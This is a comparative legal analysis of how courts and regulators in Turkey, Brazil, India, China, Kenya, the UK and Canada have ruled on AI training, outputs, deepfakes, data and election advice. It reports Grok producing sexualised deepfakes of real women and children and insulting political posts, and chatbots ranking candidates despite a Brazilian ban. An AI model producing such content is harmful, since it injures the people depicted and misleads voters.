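| Limits on output | A Turkish court blocked 50 Grok posts; Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from ranking candidates | X deleted some posts and hid others in Turkey; chatbots still ranked candidates |
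| Withdrawal from a market | No order; three Asian governments blocked Grok | X and xAI promised changes and regained access |
| Paid licence | No order | OpenAI has licensed some publishers' work voluntarily |
| Records | China's highest court lets judges demand training records; Brazil's electoral court required compliance plans | OpenAI and X filed plans in Brazil |

### Damages and licences

According to The Brazilian Report, a São Paulo appeals court ordered X, the social network in the same group as xAI, to pay 30,000 reais (5,720 US dollars) to a woman after Grok generated sexualised images of her without her consent. The court reduced the award from almost 57,000 reais.

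A company with a billion dollars in annual revenue, far less than the largest AI developers earn, takes in the 5,720 dollars awarded in about three minutes. Ten thousand such awards would equal about three weeks of its revenue. The woman's lawyer, Douglas Freitas, puts more weight on the court's reasoning, which applied consumer protection law to a social media platform and could help other claimants.

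In copyright litigation in the United States, Anthropic paid book authors 1.5 billion dollars over pirated copies, according to The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win*. That is 200 times what ANI asked OpenAI to pay for a licence. A payment that large gives developers a strong reason to check where their books come from.

Neither ANI's suit nor the Canadian publishers' suit has produced a publicly announced licence. The suits may still have affected negotiations, because a private settlement can include an undisclosed licence. Conversely, a licence signed after a suit may come from talks that began before it.

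### OpenAI's block on ANI's website

Without a court order, OpenAI blocked its crawlers (programs that collect web pages) and ChatGPT's search and retrieval functions from accessing ANI's website, according to Intepat. If CMS's date for the block is right, OpenAI imposed it in the month of ANI's licence offer and before the suit, so ANI's demand for money may have influenced OpenAI as much as the court did.

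OpenAI also had a tactical reason to block the website, because a company that has already stopped using a site can argue that an injunction is unnecessary. Justice Bansal mentioned the block when he refused an injunction.

The block on crawlers probably has worldwide effect, but it does not cover the customers' websites that carry ANI's stories.

### The deleted scans in Kenya

The clearest example of a company obeying a court is Worldcoin's operator, Tools for Humanity, which is not a frontier developer. On 5 May 2025 Justice Aburili ordered it to erase Kenyans' data. The company has deleted all of it, according to the data protection commissioner (Mwanaspoti, *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court order*), who confirmed the deletion in a public notice of 20 January 2026 (Capital Business, *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data*, 2026). The notice came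 more than eight months after the order, but the company may have deleted the data much earlier.

The court and the regulator both contributed to this result. The judge ordered the deletion, and the commissioner had the staff to supervise it. The company could also give up the scans without interrupting a business in Kenya, because the country had suspended the project in 2023.

### Posts that disappeared only in Turkey

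In July 2025, Turkish prosecutors alleged that Grok's posts had insulted President Erdogan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values. Such insults can carry up to four years in prison, according to The Star's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). An Ankara court ordered 50 of Grok's posts blocked.

X deleted some of the posts and made the rest inaccessible in Turkey, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. Turkish Minute's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security* adds that people in other countries could still read the hidden posts. A later order covered Grok's whole X account, but X had not complied when the two outlets reported on it. Even if it had, people in Turkey could still have used the version of Grok built into X.

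Bianet traces the posts to a temporary change in Grok's filters that removed restrictions on politically sensitive topics. Reversing that change probably did more to prevent new insults than blocking 50 old posts. But it is hard to credit the court with the reversal, because Grok was also being criticized for antisemitic posts at the time.

X normally hides posts country by country. In X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a filing with Brazil's electoral court, the company says it may restrict content after a valid official request if the content breaks local law but not X's own terms. X gives up little by complying this way, but the practice also limits the damage from a bad order. A court that enforces a ban on insulting the president should not decide what people in other countries can read.

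Indian judges have also given Google and Meta deadlines to remove deepfakes. Both companies build frontier models, but in those suits they were mostly hosting other people's videos, and removing a video does not change a model.

### What governments obtained from xAI

Governments obtained broader changes to Grok in January 2026, after users prompted it to make sexualised images of real women and children. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*). The Philippines later blocked it too.

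On 14 January, in a statement quoted by DW, X announced two more restrictions. It would stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whoever the user was. It would also "geoblock" the generation of such pictures, refusing requests only in places where the pictures are illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* therefore treats the limit on editing as worldwide and the limit on generation as local. The local limit applied in the United Kingdom, among other places, according to TechSpot.

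The product did not fully match the announcement. The next morning, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images on X and on Grok's own website and app (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). A free account in California could also still generate images of people in bikinis.

All three Asian governments then agreed to restore access:

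- The Philippines said on 21 January that it would lift its ban after xAI pledged to modify Grok specifically for that country, including by leaving out features that had allowed deepfakes, according to NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X’s AI Chatbot Grok* (2026).
- Malaysia restored access on 23 January after receiving confirmation that X had added safeguards, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026).
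- Indonesia announced on 1 February that it would do the same because X had promised to comply with its laws, according to The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

The blocks very likely influenced xAI, especially in the Philippines, where it promised a change for that market alone. But X had introduced its first limit the day before Indonesia acted. British and European regulators were also investigating, and California announced an investigation on the day of X's second announcement. The worldwide limit on editing could have resulted more from pressure in those larger markets than from the three countries that blocked Grok.

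After a warning in January, X told Brazil's authorities that it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. Deleting posts removes sexualised deepfakes that people have already shared, but does not stop users from generating more. The authorities checked and found that users could still generate them, and gave X five days to comply with a new order, Firstpost reports.

Regulators have an advantage over courts here because they can retest a product themselves, while a judge usually has to wait for a claimant to return with evidence that the company disobeyed. The Brazilian authorities still faced a familiar obstacle when X argued that X Corp, xAI and X's local subsidiary were legally separate, and that Grok's account should count as an ordinary user of the platform (Dias, 2026, *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes*).

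### Brazil's ban on ranking candidates

According to a commentator quoted by Patriolino and José (2025), Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) regulates AI in elections mainly because Congress has not legislated. In March 2026 the court banned chatbots from ranking, recommending or favouring candidates, even when a user asks them to.

The institute ITS Rio tested seven chatbots in March, before the rule took effect, and again in May. The average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% to 78% (*Boca de IA*, 2026).

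| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. It had refused election questions in March, but Meta replaced its underlying model in April, and by May it was ranking candidates in every answer. Without Meta AI, the average fell from 77% to 74%. The test used only twelve questions, so one answer could move a chatbot's score by eight or nine percentage points. ITS Rio also counted rankings based on any criteria, and a judge might not object to a list that follows the opinion polls.

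*Chatbots at the ballot box* (The Star, 2026) reports that in AFP's tests weeks after the ban, ChatGPT named two politicians as the "technically" best options. Such an answer would be hard to defend under the ban. The rule set no specific penalty, though a lawyer told AFP that the court could impose a daily fine. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates.

The court then issued an ordinance in July that required internet companies, including providers of generative AI, to submit compliance plans (TSE, 2026). Eleven platforms did so, according to *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026).

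OpenAI says it is committed to complying with the ordinance. Its plan, filed on 16 August, relies on several layers of safeguards rather than a single filter for elections (OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026)). Many of these safeguards are global policies. The plan cites a version of OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour from December 2025, three months before the ban. Its main scope also excludes applications that other businesses build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI evidently thought the court important enough to answer at length, but the plan is weak evidence that the ban changed ChatGPT.

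X's filing shows the limits of a local order more clearly. X Brasil says it has no technical or legal means to intervene in how Grok works, although it coordinates with the companies that do. It expected all of X's election controls to be fully working by 4 October, the day of the first-round vote. Most voters would have had months to ask for advice by then.

Lopes (2026) reports in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* that a study by the organisation Eko still found chatbots making mistakes about the election and even suggesting candidates. Her article appeared five days after OpenAI filed its plan, too soon to judge whether the plan worked. Jornal de Brasília (2026) reports in *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* that by early September prosecutors were investigating the technology companies and had asked the court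 for information about its meetings with AI platforms.

### Chinese rulings and Chinese developers

Chinese courts have an easier task because the AI companies they have ruled against so far, including both defendants in the Ultraman cases, are Chinese, so the companies' staff, records and money are within the courts' reach. These rulings therefore put little direct pressure on American developers.

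A pending case could test a stronger remedy, an injunction. According to Ran and colleagues, the video company iQIYI sued the AI start-up MiniMax in Shanghai in January 2025 over both training and output. iQIYI asked for only about 100,000 yuan, but the injunction it also wants could cost MiniMax far more if MiniMax had to retrain a model.

China's 2023 regulation on generative AI already requires a provider that discovers unlawful output to stop generating it, remove it, improve the model through retraining or other means, and report the matter. If a Chinese developer retrains a model after losing a lawsuit, the regulation may therefore be as much a cause as the ruling.

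A Chinese ruling could change what a Chinese developer's foreign users receive, but only if the developer alters the model it supplies to everyone. Filtering only the Chinese service would usually be cheaper. If the developer has released the model for download, a filter on its own service would not affect copies that other companies run.

Such a developer also has to deal with courts in the countries where it sells. In the Brazilian test, the chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had the largest fall in rankings. That fall is consistent with compliance, but DeepSeek may have changed its model for unrelated reasons, as Meta apparently did when its chatbot moved in the opposite direction.

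## Whether the rulings converge

The table shows separately whether courts agree on who wins, why, and what the loser must do. "Agree" means that the answer to a question is the same in court rulings or official guidance from at least two countries.

| Question | Outcome | Reasoning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on copyrighted works | Mostly not ruled: India provisionally favours the developer; England and China left the point open | Nothing yet to compare with India's fair dealing ruling | Nothing to compare: India refused an injunction |
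| Authorship | Agree that a machine is not an author (China, Mexico) | Differ: China looks for a user's creative choices, Mexico for human personality | Differ: damages in China, refusal to register in Mexico |
| Personal data | Not ruled on the same facts: China allows some training on public data; Kenya forbade scans without valid consent | Partly agree that permission for one use does not cover a very different one | Deletion in Kenya; not ruled in China |
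| Harmful output | Differ: a Chinese chatbot provider won, a Canadian airline lost | Mostly agree on fault (China, Canada); Brazil has used consumer law | Differ: compensation in Canada and Brazil, deletion after notice in China |
| Deepfakes | Agree that some are unlawful (India, China, Brazil) | Differ: mostly fame in India, recognisability in China, protection of voters in Brazil | Differ: takedown orders in India, damages in China, loss of candidacy in Brazil |
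| Court filings | Agree that lawyers must not cite invented cases (England, South Africa, India, China, Brazil) | Agree on a duty to check; China also requires disclosure | Differ: costs, referral to a regulator or dismissal; India also voids judgments |

Courts do not agree on the remedy in any row of the table. A judge can adopt a foreign court's reading of a right, but her powers to punish or compensate come from her own country's statutes and procedure, and depend on who can carry out the order. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* (Aneja and Shrivastava, 2026) argues that the results of copyright policy in developing countries depend on institutional capacity as well as statutory text. Kenya's supervised deletion order suggests that the same is true of data protection.

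### A Canadian judgment that India used twice

The best-documented borrowing starts with *CCH Canadian* (2004), a case about a law library's photocopying service. Canada's Supreme Court made two rulings there that later mattered in India. It held that a work is original if its author used skill and judgment, a standard that requires more than labour but less than creativity. It also described fair dealing as a user's right.

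Geist explains that India's Supreme Court drew on *CCH*'s skill-and-judgment approach in developing India's test of originality in *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak* (2008). A law publisher claimed copyright in its edited versions of the court's judgments, which rivals had copied onto CD-ROMs. The court protected some of the editors' work, such as dividing judgments into paragraphs, but not routine corrections.

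The ruling on fair dealing reached India in July 2026, when Justice Amit Bansal quoted it in ANI's suit against OpenAI. He also relied on *CCH* for the point that research by lawyers working for profit can be fair dealing. The test of originality, borrowed earlier, limited what ANI could protect in a news report. *Llama in India*, a TechnoLlama post by the copyright scholar Andrés Guadamuz, notes that repeating facts and some of ANI's syntax did not infringe under that test.

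Geist credits Canadian law with "the key role" in the Delhi ruling, which slightly overstates its influence. According to SpicyIP, the judge based the idea of a user's right on a 2008 Delhi decision as well as on *CCH*. He also had a separate argument on commercial use, based on the wording of India's own Act. *CCH* supported his reading, but he might have reached it anyway.

Part of the Delhi ruling may now influence the Canadian publishers' suit against OpenAI. An Ontario judge must already treat fair dealing as a user's right, so the ruling would be useful mainly as an example of applying that right to training. But Canada's Act lists research and private study, not "private use", so a developer there would have to show that training is research. The judge would also apply *CCH*'s six factors, which include how much the defendant copied and whether it had alternatives. Justice Bansal's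 three questions about fairness left out both. *CCH* may help OpenAI more than the Delhi ruling does, because it held that the availability of a licence is irrelevant to whether a dealing is fair. The publishers therefore could not rely simply on other newspapers' sales of licences to AI developers.

### What the Delhi court took from America and Germany

Justice Bansal declined to adopt the American four-factor test of fair use, but he used conclusions American judges had reached by applying it. He cited *Bartz v. Anthropic* for the difference between lawfully acquired books and copies from pirate libraries. TechnoLlama reports that he also cited *Bartz*, *Kadrey v. Meta* and the Google Books case when he considered whether ChatGPT competes with ANI. According to SpicyIP, his questions resemble a mix of two American factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market, with the public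 interest added. He was more permissive about commercial use than American courts, which still give it some weight.

Three days after the ruling, the Delhi High Court corrected a paragraph that had cited *Bartz* where the judge meant *Kadrey*. The correction changed nothing else, but it matters because the judge in *Kadrey* warned that training without permission would often be unlawful, since AI output could flood the market for the original works. Meta won largely because the authors who sued it had not produced evidence of that harm. ANI had no evidence of lost revenue either, so *Kadrey* fits the result in Delhi, but it would also help a publisher that had such evidence.

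ANI relied on *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a German society that collects royalties for songwriters won in Munich because ChatGPT had memorised and reproduced song lyrics. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI memory is fragile garbage lasts forever*, the Munich court accepted that developers may train on lawfully accessible works unless the owner has opted out, but held that the model must not store those works in its parameters. Justice Bansal distinguished the case because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics word for word in response to ordinary prompts, whereas ANI had used what he called adversarial ones.

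The judge did not need to rely on the point about prompts, because ANI's articles were newer than the models. A songwriter whose lyrics were online for years before a model was trained could still cite *GEMA* in Delhi.

He also distinguished two American cases that ANI cited, *Associated Press v. Meltwater* and *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. According to AZB & Partners, he reasoned that those cases involved direct scraping or verbatim reproduction and this one did not. The scraping distinction is hard to reconcile with his own finding that OpenAI accessed ANI's articles from India and sent them abroad.

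Justice Bansal thus followed foreign rulings that helped OpenAI and distinguished those that helped ANI. The weakness of ANI's evidence explains much of this. But no foreign judgment bound him, and another judge could choose differently among the same rulings. ANI might now point the appeal judges to a second Munich ruling, against the music generator Suno. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* says the ruling makes offshore training "no safe harbor". The Suno ruling is a weak precedent for ANI to cite, because it depended on a forum open only to collecting societies and is not final. *GEMA v. OpenAI* is also under appeal.

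The first Munich ruling and *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which lawyers often contrast, may disagree less than they appear to. In *Getty*, the English court held that a model's weights were not an infringing copy. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* calls the contrast sharp, and Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* finds no international consensus. But the courts had different facts before them. The London judge had evidence that the weights did not store Getty's photographs, while the Munich court found that OpenAI's model had memorised the lyrics. Given the same evidence, the two courts might have reached the same result.

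### How China aligns its courts

In China, the Supreme People's Court can guide lower courts directly, so convergence does not depend only on judges noticing one another's rulings. In March 2026 Li Jian of the Supreme People's Court said that it would distil rules from individual rulings to guide lower courts, MLex reports. Much of the material comes from an internal platform where judges ask legal questions. According to the Supreme People's Court Monitor, the platform had recorded more than 890,000 responses, most of them not public, by the time of the court's 2026 work report. Drafting the September 2026 Opinions included a review of the AI questions asked most often there and of cases in the official database.

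This is much faster than borrowing between countries. The drafting took well under two years, while *CCH*'s ruling on fair dealing took 22 years to reach a Delhi judgment on AI. But a litigant cannot challenge an internal answer she has never seen, and a foreign judge cannot borrow it. Foreign influence on the drafting is also hard to trace. The Supreme People's Court Monitor describes how the drafters studied foreign legislation and judicial practice, but a policy document does not have to cite its sources as a judgment usually does.

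Nor can a top court impose a consensus that its own drafters lack, as the two copyright questions missing from the Opinions show.

### What comparative scholars have found

Scholars disagree about convergence partly because they measure different things. *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training* (Sag and Yu, 2025) surveys jurisdictions including the United States, Japan, Singapore, China and the United Kingdom. It finds an "emerging international equilibrium" that allows training AI on copyrighted works without permission in some circumstances but not all. It warns that American litigation, licensing deals and the European Union's AI Act could upset that equilibrium.

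"Some circumstances" covers both Singapore's commercial exception and the United Kingdom's non-commercial one. A developer choosing where to train cares far more about that difference than about the shared principle. *Global Copyright Risks for AI Training* (2025), which compares the EU, the United States, Japan and China, finds that they converge on having an exception but diverge on the mechanisms. In *Location Is All You Need*, Rättzén (2024) examined where a developer should train and found "considerable divergence", with India among his examples.

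*Judicial Responses to AI-Generated Works* (Ampovska, 2025) compared case law on authorship from the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Australia and China and found "only partial alignment". The courts agreed that copyright requires human creativity but disagreed on how much. The evidence is thin, since four of the 13 cases in the paper's table were pending and three date from 2012 or earlier, before today's image generators.

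Liu, in *From Adversarial Litigation to Licensing Markets AI Copyright Governance in Transition*, goes further and concludes that a global standard of "human contribution" has emerged. The paper's supporting table lists one American case and two Chinese ones, too few to establish a global standard, and names the wrong court for the American appeal ruling.

Scholars classify the United Kingdom differently, so a count of converging countries could change without any court changing its position. Ampovska groups it with the United States and Australia, as a country that insists on a human author. Bui Thi Hai (2026), in *Copyright Protection in the Age of Generative AI*, groups it with China, Japan and Singapore, as a country that takes an expansive approach. British law gives both classifications some support, because it requires originality but also protects computer-generated works with no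 human author. No recent judgment has settled how these two rules fit together for generative AI.

### One singer in four countries

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot in the United States on the website of a local newspaper, including its recorded interviews. The chatbot then falsely tells several users that a local singer was convicted of theft, and sings to them in an imitation of her voice. Assume the service is available in her country and people who know her saw the answer. The newspaper can sue over the training, and the singer can sue over the accusation and the imitation.

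| Country | Training | Invented crime | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Probably fails: section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act, as read in ANI's suit | Probably succeeds: common law of defamation | Uncertain: the *Arijit Singh* test requires a celebrity |
| China | Probably fails: the Copyright Law may not cover copying abroad | Probably succeeds if the provider ignores a notice: Civil Code and 2026 Opinions | Probably succeeds: article 1023 of the Civil Code and the Opinions |
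| United Kingdom | Probably fails: the copying took place abroad, and *Getty* blocks a claim over the model | Probably succeeds if it caused serious harm: Defamation Act 2013 | Probably fails: no general right in a voice |
| Brazil | Uncertain: the 1998 copyright law has no exception for training, but may not cover copying abroad | Probably succeeds: article 5 of the constitution and the consumer code | Probably succeeds: article 5 of the constitution |

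The newspaper does badly almost everywhere, but for different reasons. It would lose in India because the training was fair dealing, and in the United Kingdom because the training took place abroad. If the developer trained its model in the United Kingdom, the result there could reverse, since British law has no exception for commercial training.

The singer's best claim is over the invented crime. In India and England she would not have to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer would have to prove that the accusation was true. An Indian court would also have to consider *Shreya Singhal* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a platform has to remove content only after a court or government order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists that holding among those that govern AI in India. The holding should not protect the developer, because it applies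 to information from third parties and the chatbot wrote the accusation itself.

In England, a defamation claimant must show serious harm to her reputation, and since *Lachaux* (2019) judges have looked at a statement's actual effect as well as its meaning. A statement about a musician might meet that test if three people at her record label read it, but might not if the three readers were strangers. A Brazilian judge could hold the developer liable without fault under the consumer code, which also protects bystanders injured by a defective service. A São Paulo court has applied consumer law to images that Grok generated. In China, a claimant has a much stronger case if she first complains to the provider and it does nothing.

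The four countries differ most on her claim over the voice. Brazil's constitution expressly protects the reproduction of a person's voice. In China she would have to show that the public, or at least followers of local music, could recognise her. As in the voice actor's case, a licence from the owner of the recording would not protect the developer.

In India, a singer known in one district might not be famous enough for protection, though she might persuade a judge to extend the order that protected Akira Nandan. In England she would need to prove passing off, which requires listeners to think that she endorsed the product or was connected with it. The actor Alastair Sim failed to get an interim injunction in *Sim v. Heinz* (1959) after a television advertisement imitated his voice. If a chatbot announced "this is an imitation", her claim would probably fail.

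### Similar old laws or shared learning

The results over the invented crime would be similar in all four countries even if no judge had read a foreign ruling about chatbots, because each country already protected reputation. This suggests that much of the agreement between courts can be explained more simply by the similar laws they started with.

If courts agree because judges learn from one another, agreement should follow an influential ruling and sometimes occur even where the laws are worded differently. If they agree because of the old laws they apply, they should reach the same result before they have any contact, and different results where a legislature has changed the text.

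Courts agree most about court filings, and the evidence there mainly supports the explanation that their agreement comes from old laws. A South African court borrowed from *Ayinde* within weeks of the ruling, but the South African judge in *Mavundla* had punished the same conduct about five months before *Ayinde*. *Ayinde* gave later judges a convenient list of sanctions for breaching a duty they already enforced.

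Mexico's refusal to treat a machine as an author is similar. The draft judgment quotes the United Kingdom's Supreme Court on DABUS, but Mexico's statute already defined an author as a natural person, so the court could have reached the same result without the quotation.

Rulings on fair dealing can diverge when a country changes the wording of the defence. India, Canada and the United Kingdom all inherited it from Britain's Copyright Act of 1911, which is one reason Indian courts can easily draw on Canadian judgments. The United Kingdom later limited the research purpose to non-commercial research, so a judge there who agreed with Canada's *CCH* judgment could still be unable to use it to excuse a company's AI training.

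Learning from other courts matters more where the statute leaves the judge a choice. Neither the Indian nor the Canadian statute describes fair dealing as a user's right. Judges developed that idea, and it encouraged Justice Bansal to read "private or personal use, including research" broadly enough to cover a company training a commercial model. A judge who tended to read exceptions narrowly could have ruled for ANI on the same words. Sag and Yu leave out this kind of influence when they explain the trend towards permitting training. They point to the distinction between ideas and expression, competition over AI, and a "race to the middle" among countries reforming their laws. The last two work mostly through governments and legislatures.

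An Ontario ruling for OpenAI would not show which explanation is right, because *CCH* already binds the judge there. It would be better evidence if a court in a country such as Brazil, whose copyright law does not descend from the 1911 Act, adopted the idea of a user's right and read an exception differently as a result.
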